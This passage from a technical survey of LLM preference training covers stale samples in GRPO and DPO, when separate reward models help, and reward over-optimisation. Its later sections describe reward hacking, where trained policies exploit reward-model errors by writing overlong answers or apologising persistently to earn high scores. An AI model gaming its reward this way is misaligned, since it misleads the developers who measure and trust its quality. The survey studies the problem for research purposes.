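|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.0000005 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.0000002 | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 0.0000001 | stable | stable | 320 |

Stability depended on the learning rate multiplied by the interval. Every run in the table with a product of 0.0000016 or less stayed stable, and every run with a product of 0.0000032 or more collapsed. Doubling the interval therefore roughly halved the highest safe learning rate.

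Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate. With sampling every 32 updates, halving the learning rate from 0.0000002 to 0.0000001 delayed collapse from 160 updates to 320. A developer who stopped the slower run after 300 updates would have thought it was stable. Lowering the rate slightly more, to 0.00000008, prevented collapse, and the run remained stable for about 1,400 updates. Qwen3-8B, which the researchers tested at one sampling interval, followed the same pattern but took twice as long to collapse at each learning rate.

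The paper's explanation is that stale responses introduce an error that grows with the distance the policy has moved since it last sampled. If the error keeps pushing the policy further in the direction it is already moving, even after each new sample, the policy eventually drifts too far for the GRPO loss to guide it reliably. This explanation is a theoretical model that depends on several assumptions. The measurements mostly come from one run per setting, although three repetitions with the 3-billion-parameter model at the longest sampling interval gave identical collapse times.

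The learning rate could explain why other researchers have used stale samples with GRPO successfully. For example, *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) reports no overall loss of performance on mathematics when the sampling model stayed fixed for ten iterations. An interval of ten is within the table's stable range if the learning rate is low enough.

DPO may be stable over a much wider range. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled every 100 updates in some of their mathematics runs, where the learning rate multiplied by the interval was 0.0001, about 30 times the value at which GRPO collapsed. The comparison is very rough, because the models differed and the large epsilon made the DPO updates smaller than the learning rate suggests. But it is consistent with Noukhovitch and colleagues' finding that DPO is the most robust to old samples.

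### Correcting for stale samples

PPO and GRPO correct for stale samples with the same probability ratio that they clip. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that as samples age, a few responses get very large ratios and dominate the update.

The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, measures this problem. Four responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one has a weight of 10 and the others 0.5 each, the effective sample size is 1.3, so the update is almost as noisy as one based on a single response. One method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and uses a baseline designed for stale data. With this method, training remained stable on responses up to 128 updates old.

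*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a further difficulty with GRPO. GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group, so it can't use any of them until the slowest is complete. By then, the responses that finished earlier are more out of date.

Some researchers have designed losses for old samples from the start. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method of this kind matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming while using far fewer samples. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) applies another such loss to mathematics and preference training. These methods weaken the case for strict on-policy sampling, since some of the harm attributed to old samples comes from losses that handle them badly.

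Asynchronous training can avoid stale samples. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system that generates and trains at the same time but trains only on responses from the current policy. Scheduling is somewhat less flexible, but developers can use the system without changing their training algorithm.

### How fresh samples need to be for each task

For mathematics with an automatic checker, DPO can probably run for 100 updates between rounds of sampling if the training set is large. Plain GRPO needs a shorter interval or a lower learning rate, and developers should test the interval and learning rate together for as long as they intend to train. Most of the 2026 evidence on stale samples comes from mathematics and similar tasks, where the labels remain correct however much the policy changes.

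For chat with a reward model, sampling every five updates is safer than sampling every ten, and a delay of one batch appears harmless. For summarisation, a small policy trained with PPO should get new samples every update or two, while a policy with a few billion parameters trained with online DPO can go much longer without them.

The type of task does not fully predict how much fresh samples help. Tang and colleagues found that they mattered least for chat, but Lanchantin and colleagues saw their largest gains on chat. Work by Tajwar and colleagues suggests a reason. The reward model in Lanchantin and colleagues' study favoured long answers, so its highest-scoring responses may have been ones the starting model seldom wrote. The Chatbot Arena preferences in Tang and colleagues' study may have favoured answers that were already common.

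Before training, developers can check whether a fixed dataset may be enough by sampling several responses to each prompt from the starting policy and having the labeller score them. A fixed dataset may be enough if the policy often writes responses close to the best that the labeller has seen from any source. If such responses are rare, training will probably require new samples from the policy as it improves.

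## What a separate reward model adds

RLHF labels fresh responses with a reward model trained on the same preference pairs that DPO uses directly. Neither the reward model nor sampling from the policy can add information about human preferences to those pairs. Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions both steps bring no benefit, and then try to explain why they help in practice.

### When a reward model makes no difference

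The proof treats every policy as a reward model. In the simplest version, which has no reference policy, a policy's score for a response is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that response. RLHF then maximises reward plus a bonus for varied responses, and the best policy assigns each response a probability proportional to e^reward.

If a separate reward model can represent exactly the same scores as the policy network, reward modeling and direct training minimize the same Bradley-Terry loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same best scores. For example, if the best-fitting policy gives response A 80% of the time and B 20%, their scores are the log-probabilities −0.22 and −1.61. Reinforcement learning turns these back into probabilities of e^−0.22 = 80% and e^−1.61 = 20%, which is the same policy that direct training finds.

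With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the policy network can represent the best of all possible policies, but it places no condition on which responses the data cover. This doesn't contradict the coverage argument for RLHF, which assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded. A reward model that exactly matched the policy network could give an unseen response an extreme score too.

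### A gain without new human labels

Swamy and colleagues tried to reproduce these conditions by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. DPO and the reward model started from the same model and used the same human-labelled pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new preference pair. The policy wrote all the summaries before this training began, so this was a single round of iterative DPO.

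Every run used the DPO loss with the same settings, and GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries. The table gives average win rates over three runs:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
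| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same number of updates as one pass of offline DPO, online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model had a win rate about 6 points higher at both model sizes. For the smaller model, a round of online DPO raised the offline DPO policy's win rate from 49.7% to 59.3% with no new human labels. A second pass through the old pairs raised it by only 2.5 points.

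Part of the 59.3% may come from using the offline DPO policy as that run's new reference, which let it move further from the fine-tuned model. The runs that started from the fine-tuned model avoid this problem, but their new pairs still differed from the old ones in two ways. The policy had generated the responses, and the reward model had picked the best and worst of 25.

### Explanations that don't fully fit

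One possible explanation is that responses from the current policy are valuable in themselves, as Tang and colleagues concluded. Swamy and colleagues reply that the labels on these responses are only a reward model's estimates, and that one could in principle calculate the best policy from the reward model without sampling. This is a good argument that the samples add no information beyond the reward model, but training doesn't calculate the best policy exactly, and extra samples might make a good policy easier to find.

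To test that possibility, they nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. More samples evidently helped little by that point, although the original samples might still have been essential.

Offline DPO may also fail to keep the policy close to its reference, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples, as HyPO does, doesn't fully close it, and SimPO performs well without any reference policy. Online and offline DPO also used the same form of constraint on the policy in these experiments.

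A reward model might instead make better use of varied data. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze, where a reward model can learn the task by comparing a few successful routes with all kinds of failures, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. To test this, they replaced the human-labelled summaries, which came from many different models, with a narrower dataset of summaries written by the fine-tuned model and labelled in pairs by GPT-4o. Offline DPO then had a win rate of 56.8%, and a further round of online DPO raised it to 65.2%. The reward model's benefit therefore did not depend on varied data.

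The same experiment also suggests that the source of the responses matters. When online DPO started from the fine-tuned model, both methods learned from that model's summaries. Online DPO's win rate was then 58.8%, only 2 points higher than offline DPO's, down from the earlier 6-point lead. The larger gain came from sampling the improved policy and labelling its summaries with the reward model.

Finally, reward models may simply judge responses better. The researchers measured the likelihood that three kinds of model gave to held-out human labels, where 0.5 is guessing:

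| Source of the scores | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO policy's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Implicit reward without a reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

Likelihood also depends on how confident a model is, so a low likelihood can come from small score gaps as well as wrong rankings. But the models came out in the same order when each had to pick the best of up to 25 new summaries, which depends only on ranking. Swamy and colleagues accept that separate reward models generalise better. They asked why, since the networks had the same starting point and the same data.

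### Why scoring may be simpler than writing

One explanation for why a separate reward model helps is the generation-verification gap, which is the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. For example, checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving it.

A reward model the same size as the policy can represent just as many functions, so learning a reward model doesn't automatically take fewer examples than learning a policy. However, neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones. If people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, a reward model may learn it from few examples. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies.

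Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training would give the same result as RLHF if it could be limited to those policies. They know of no practical way to do this except to train a reward model and then optimise a policy against it.

A policy is harder to learn than a reward model because each word's probability depends on what might follow. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 if it ends with the right answer and 0 otherwise, and β is 1. A reward model only has to recognise the right answer, but a policy also has to give each opening the right probability. If the reference policy uses two openings equally often, and answers correctly 80% of the time after one and 20% after the other, the optimal policy uses the better opening 64% of the time. To match that probability, the policy has to learn how the reference policy tends to continue after each opening, as well as what people prefer.

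DPO's formula doesn't remove this difficulty. The implicit reward of a complete response can equal its true reward, up to a constant, but the network computes it from the probabilities of individual tokens, and the correct probability for each token depends on the tokens that could follow it.

When researchers used reward models to choose among several summaries, a model with 1.4 billion parameters was almost as good as one with 6.9 billion. But a larger policy wrote clearly better summaries. This suggests that scoring summaries takes a smaller network than writing them.

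They then looked for tasks where scoring an answer should be no easier than writing one. One was to summarise a post in two words, which leaves little to plan. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 23.2%, so the usual large gain almost disappeared.

The other task scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one hidden from the policy. A reward model could predict this score perfectly only if it could reproduce the hidden summary. Online DPO scored 0.352, slightly below the 0.354 of the offline policy it started from. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so the starting policy could still be improved.

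These results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations, because neither test changes only the difficulty of scoring. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. With ROUGE-L, any reward model is likely to be inaccurate, because the text that determines the score is hidden.

A stronger test would use far more preference data, because with unlimited data DPO should learn the policy directly and the gap should close. Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the summarisation data and found a fairly steady gap of 10 to 12 points. They suggest that even the full dataset is much too small to determine the best policy. If they are right, the prediction is still untested. A gap that persisted with vastly more data would count against the hypothesis, as would a large advantage for online training on a task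 where scoring was demonstrably as hard as writing.

If the hypothesis is right, RLHF should also bring larger gains on tasks that need longer planning, such as extended conversations or work by AI agents. But agents often receive true rewards from a program, which would favour online training for a different reason, so a fair test would have to give DPO the same labels.

### When the policy or the reward model is too limited

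The equivalence proof assumes that the networks can represent what they need to learn. Shi and colleagues work out what happens when they cannot, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimal policy** | RLHF and DPO both find it | DPO finds it, but RLHF may not |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF finds the best policy available, but DPO may not | Either method may do better |

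RLHF has the advantage when the policy is too limited but the reward model is not, because it evaluates each available policy on the responses that policy would give, while DPO evaluates it on how well it ranks pairs of responses from the reference policy.

For example, suppose three responses A, B and C have rewards of 3, 0 and −3, the reference policy gives each a third of the time, and β is 1. The optimal policy gives A 95% of the time. Now suppose the network is so limited that it can produce only these two policies:

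| | A | B | C | Expected reward minus KL penalty | Average DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated policy | 90% | 1% | 9% | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| Spread-out policy | 60% | 36% | 4% | 1.38 | 0.26 |

With a correct reward model, RLHF selects the concentrated policy. That policy wrongly ranks C above B, but the error has little effect in practice because the policy rarely produces either response. DPO selects the spread-out policy instead, because its loss gives the misranked pair as much weight as any other.

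Online DPO does not always solve this problem. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which it does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling method designed to make its updates resemble RLHF's.

DPO has the advantage when the reward model is too limited but the policy is not. RLHF then optimises the wrong reward however much data it has, while DPO can learn the right policy directly from the preferences. For instance, RLHF with a reward model that could measure only length would never train a policy to be accurate.

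When both networks are too limited, which method does better usually depends on which network represents preferences better. If they can represent the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well. Online DPO can then beat both, because it collects preference labels on the policy's own responses and can use its limited capacity to rank those. Like the convergence theorem for on-policy DPO, this result assumes that the new labels reflect true preferences.

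The researchers tested the cases with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF beat online DPO. When they limited the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer, DPO did better. RLHF also did worse when they limited both, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy.

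These are small experiments designed to create each case, and developers rarely know which case they are in. A reward model with fewer parameters than the policy isn't necessarily too limited, because scoring responses may need a smaller network than generating them. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion.

It is also hard to tell which case a past result belongs to. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model explains why DPO beat PPO at writing positive film reviews in the original DPO paper. But DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the true scores, which a weak reward model cannot explain.

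### When preferences depend on a few features

Even when both networks are adequate, a reward model may need less data. Shi and colleagues prove this for an artificial task in which the policy writes just two tokens. The network describes each token with d features, but only k of them affect the first token's reward. With n preference pairs and ignoring constants, the average squared errors in the reward gaps are:

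- separate reward model: k × log(d) / n
- DPO's implicit reward: d / n

With 1,000 features, 10 that matter and a million pairs, the reward model's error is about 0.00007 and DPO's is 0.001, 14 times larger. The reward model can rely on the few features that matter, but DPO's first-token probabilities also depend on the rewards of possible second tokens, which can involve all 1,000 features.

The advantage would probably be smaller in practice. The researchers cite Yao and colleagues, who found that an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 1,000 features, that would make DPO's error only about 2 to 3.5 times larger.

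The proof also requires searching for the best small set of features, which is generally too slow for large models. A faster method guarantees only that the error is at most √(k × log(d) / n), which is 0.008 in the example, compared with 0.001 for DPO. The proven minimum for DPO's error applies only when n is at least about d², and with that much data the faster method's guarantee is always weaker than DPO's. The faster method's actual error could still be lower than DPO's, but the theorem doesn't show this. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method.

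In a small experiment, researchers trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs labelled for safety or overall quality. The separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell, although both fitted at least 85% of their training pairs.

### How accurate implicit rewards are

Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO would generalise to unfamiliar data compared with a separate reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), Lin, Seto and colleagues compared the two by training each on one preference dataset at a time and testing it on several others. They used Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

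On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the separate reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward in 52% of experiments, effectively a tie. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of experiments. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The separate reward model was also more accurate when only the prompts or only the responses changed.

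A few points of accuracy can matter when the scores label new training data. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO with Gemma 2B after an initial round of offline DPO. When they used the DPO policy's own implicit reward to label fresh responses, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 11.1%. When they used a separate reward model trained on the original preference pairs, it rose to 13.9%.

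*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, even though its reward belongs to a policy. The generation-verification gap therefore does not explain why implicit reward models perform worse than separate ones.

An implicit reward measures how much more likely a response has become relative to the reference policy, not how likely it is. It can therefore rank answers perfectly even when the policy almost never produces a correct one. For example, with β at 0.1, a policy's implicit reward can be 1 point higher for every correct answer than for every incorrect one, while correct answers have become at most about 22,000 times more likely. If the reference policy produced a correct answer once in a trillion tries, the new policy would still do so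 less than once in 45 million.

The researchers demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. They trained Pythia-1B to tell valid routes from invalid ones. The implicit reward was right on 99.3% of test pairs and the separate reward model on 98.0%. However, the policy behind the implicit reward could not write any valid routes.

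This refutes the claim that learning to judge requires learning to write, but not Swamy and colleagues' broader hypothesis about how much data a method needs to learn a good policy. If anything, the experiment shows why accurate rankings aren't enough, since a policy that can recognise valid routes but can't write them is useless to someone who wants a route.

Razin and colleagues argue that implicit rewards, such as the one in DPO, depend too much on exact wording. A separate reward model scores a response from the network's final hidden state, which tends to reflect meaning. If training raises the score of "I agree with that", a response with a similar hidden state, such as "Yes, that's right", should score higher too. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the response's own tokens. Making "I" more likely as the first word makes "Yes" less likely, so "Yes, that's right"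 can lose reward even though it means the same thing.

The researchers tested this with prompts that asked models whether they agreed with a statement. The training data always preferred agreement, using four fixed ways to agree and four to disagree. The separate reward model and the implicit reward both ranked these responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the separate reward model was still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward ranked agreement higher only about 2% of the time, which is far worse than guessing.

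Such extreme results are unlikely with ordinary preference data, whose wording varies much more. But the pattern also appeared when the researchers trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Separate reward models were usually more accurate after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. They were also more accurate on the original test set, whose responses naturally use different wording from the training data. The implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and programming.

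This last result limits the conclusion from Lin and colleagues, who tested mainly chat and summarisation. Separate reward models have a clear advantage when similar content appears in new words, but not necessarily when the subject changes. Changes in wording are particularly important for preference training because a policy's wording shifts as it learns.

Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on randomly flipped labels. The implicit reward could memorise the random labels, while the separate reward model stayed at chance. This suggests that the implicit reward can fit noise more easily. Separate reward models can also overfit, as InstructGPT's did.

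### A reward model without fresh responses

Distillation trains the policy offline on a reward model's scores for existing responses, so it can separate the benefit of a reward model from the benefit of new responses. Fisch and colleagues' reward distillation method uses the differences between those scores.

Zhang and colleagues proposed DP3O, a version of preference distillation that uses the probability the reward model gives to each human label. DPO in effect sets a target of 100% for every preferred response, while DP3O's target is a weighted average of 100% and the reward model's probability. With equal weights, a close pair with a probability of 60% gets a target of 80%, and a clearer pair at 95% gets 97.5%. A target of 80% is met when the implicit rewards differ by 1.39, so training doesn't push the gap beyond that, as it would under DPO.

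They compared methods in the setup of their label-noise experiment, which used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but with clean labels. All four methods below started with the same labelled pairs:

| Method | Separate reward model | New responses | Wins against the fine-tuned model | Wins against the dataset's preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | No | 78.6% | 47.9% |
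| Reward distillation | Yes | No | 79.5% | 49.7% |
| DP3O | Yes | No | 82.7% | 53.2% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | Yes | Yes | 84.3% | 61.1% |

DP3O closed 71% of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO by one measure and 40% by the other, so a reward model can help even when the policy never trains on a new response. The paper calls DP3O's results comparable to those of iterative DPO, but the two methods differ by a substantial 8 points when measured against the dataset's preferred responses.

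The researchers also tested whether softer targets alone explained DP3O's benefit. Two methods that soften every label by the same amount had win rates of only 71.2% and 73.5% against the fine-tuned model, lower than ordinary DPO's. DP3O also did worse when its probabilities came from an implicit reward instead of a separate reward model. The benefit evidently came from the reward model's ability to distinguish close pairs from clear ones.

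Distillation is also more robust to poor labels. With 30% of labels flipped, DP3O won 71.4% of comparisons against the fine-tuned model, about 4 points more than iterative DPO. With 45% flipped, DP3O still won 54.2%, while iterative DPO made the policy much worse than its starting point. A probability near 50% changes the policy little, and DP3O also keeps some weight on the original labels, so it depends less on the reward model.

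The gains were smaller for larger models. With Mistral 7B, DP3O scored 17.6% on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, compared with 15.1% for DPO. With Llama 3 8B, the scores were 19.3% and 18.2%. Reward distillation beat DPO with Mistral but not with Llama. Zhang and colleagues took baseline scores from the SimPO paper, so differences in training setup may account for part of these small gaps.

In the chat experiments on coverage, offline preference distillation also did worse than offline DPO. But a reward model had labelled the responses for both methods, so DPO already benefited from the reward model's labels.

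## Over-optimisation with and without a reward model

A policy trained against a reward model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. DPO has no separate reward model, but its policies also tend to improve at first and then get worse as they move further from the reference policy, although the cause is somewhat different.

### Measuring quality with a gold reward model

Over-optimisation means that true quality falls while the score being optimised keeps rising. Measuring it takes a very large number of quality judgements, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000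 of these pairs, then optimised responses against a proxy and measured the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, while reinforcement learning (here PPO) changes the policy itself. In both cases, the proxy score kept rising but the gold score peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

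- Best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b how fast the improvement wears off. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results with n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula fits well except near d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

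Larger reward models delay the decline. In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for every proxy, but b fell steadily as the proxy grew. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.12, the gold score peaks at 1.2, at a KL divergence of about 106. Reducing b to 0.10 raises the peak to 2.0 and moves it to a divergence of about 400.

The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. It started out better but gained less. The KL penalty acted much like ending the run early, because it made the policy stop moving sooner but did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

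Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. A divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be unsafe for another, so we can't tell whether PPO or DPO is more robust by comparing the divergences at which their performance peaks.

The gold model is also only a substitute for human judgement. If labellers prefer answers that merely look right, a policy can exploit that preference too, and this experiment would not detect it.

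### How far preference data can support optimisation

More preference data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't help.

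Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they find that the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The problem resembles choosing the best of many random draws. The number of comparisons, M, limits how many candidates anyone can rank, and the KL limit, K, determines how strongly a policy can favour the best of them. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting policy brings no more improvement. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises log M by only 2.3, so the useful divergence grows very slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the maximum improvement by about 40%.

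They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores as M grew, but a formula using log M without the square root did almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when labels were noisy. The experiments therefore support steeply diminishing returns more strongly than they support this exact formula.

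The theory also assumes that one response's quality provides no information about another's, whereas real reward models generalise. The researchers only selected or reweighted responses from an existing model and did not train any policies, so the formula remains untested for PPO and DPO.

The formula describes quality levelling off but not declining. Limited data can explain why improvement stops, but quality declines only if the training method keeps changing the policy after the data stop being informative.

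### The same pattern in DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for over-optimisation in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss falls to zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin. For each loss and model size, they tried seven values of β to vary how far the policy could move from the reference policy. They then used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

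With all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. When β allowed large divergence, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies did best after about a quarter of the data, or 23,000 pairs, then got worse while the divergence kept growing. The researchers tested only a few checkpoints during training, so the timing of the peak is approximate. They saw similar declines with DPO and SLiC when they trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

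Over-optimisation depended on both the loss and the model's size. At the same β, IPO moved less far from the reference model and was less prone to over-optimisation, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest, and their performance began to decline almost immediately. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policy size had little effect, but in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger implicit reward model. Larger reward models were more robust in Gao and colleagues' experiments too.

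Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well, so the match doesn't establish that the two methods follow the same law. Win rates did still rise and then fall without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

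### How RLHF exploits a reward model's errors

A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent random error, with equal variance in each. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in quality. Choosing higher-scoring responses still improves quality, but by half as much as it raises the score.

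Random error of this kind slows improvement without reversing it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in the data, the reward model may learn that length is always good. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer helps. In other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

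Policies can also exploit features other than length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The policy apologised persistently, which earned it high rewards, until training collapsed.

### How DPO extrapolates beyond its preference pairs

In DPO, the policy generates no responses during training, so it can't search for ones that a reward model overrates. DPO instead fails when the preference data covers too few responses, because the loss does not stop bad unlabelled ones from becoming more likely.

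Rafailov and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that chose three actions in sequence, each from three options. It first learned to imitate three sequences and then trained on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, usually concentrating it on a few. Repeated DPO runs gave different results, which is consistent with many policies minimising the loss.

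They also suggest a reason why a small β makes this worse. The calculation assumes that the value of a partly written response depends on every possible next token, including tokens absent from the data. The value is β times the logarithm of the sum of e^(token value/β). Suppose ten tokens should each have a value of 0, but the network gives one of them a value of 1. This mistake raises the value of the partial response by 0.16 when β is 1 and by 0.77 when β is 0.1. With a small β, a single overrated token therefore largely determines the result.

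Length shows how far DPO can extrapolate from a weak pattern. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the responses in two datasets:

| Dataset | Preferred responses, average tokens | Rejected responses, average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| Reddit summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 |

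The preferred responses in the training data were only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β produced longer responses.

The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the original preference pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the DPO policies' own responses. A developer who checked the implicit reward only on the preference pairs would have missed this dependence on length.

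Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and when β kept the policy closer to the reference model. They hypothesise that a policy relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or must stay close to the reference model.

### How iterative methods compound errors

Iterative methods can repeat the labeller's mistakes. Suppose long and short answers to a prompt are equally good and equally common, but the labeller gives long answers an extra 0.1 points. With β at 0.1 and perfect training, the first round makes long answers 2.7 times as likely as short ones. If the reference policy is updated each round, the same bias applies again. If the policy also acts as the judge, training on long answers may increase its bias, for example to 0.2 points in the second round and 0.3 in the third:

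| Share of long answers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge and reference policy | 50% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Fixed judge, updated reference policy | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Judge's bias grows, updated reference policy | 50% | 73% | 95% | 99.8% |

The growth in the last row is an assumption, since a model's judgement could also improve with training. But even a labeller that doesn't change can do more harm with each round, as in Zhang and colleagues' label-noise experiment.

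Retraining the reward model between rounds may not break this cycle. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy's responses determine what the next reward model learns from, an influence that standard training ignores. Accounting for it would steer the policy away from overrated responses, since retraining should lower their scores.

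One analysis shows that ignoring the policy's influence on the next reward model can lead to a cycle in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces them. In small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too limited to represent true quality. Accurate labels may then not be enough, because the reward model cannot fit them everywhere. Adding a penalty for this influence prevented the collapse in simulations and with Llama 3.2 1B. It is unclear how often the problem occurs with the much larger reward models that developers use.

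### Retraining on fresh labels

Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that retraining the reward model helps, but by less each time. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gain over a single round is b × d × log k. In the earlier example, where b is 0.12, a second round adds 0.86 points at the original peak, a third adds 0.50 and a fourth adds 0.36. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

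In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining over four rounds. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label responses to 1,000 prompts per round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation always remained.

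Training each reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best, partly because it provided more labels. But training on only the latest round's labels also prevented the collapse, with no more labels than in the first round, so labelling fresh responses was useful in itself.

Restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model each round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the effects of early over-optimisation persisted, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Ordinary iterative DPO also continues from the latest policy, so it may have similar trouble recovering, although Wolf and colleagues did not test DPO. Restarting discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds, but the labels from those rounds still improve the reward model.

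### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, on the assumption that they will make different mistakes. Suppose three models score one response 3, 2.8 and −1, and another 1.5, 1.4 and 1.6. The first has the higher average, 1.6 against 1.5. A cautious method compares the lowest scores instead, −1 and 1.4, and chooses the second response, which all three models rate as fairly good.

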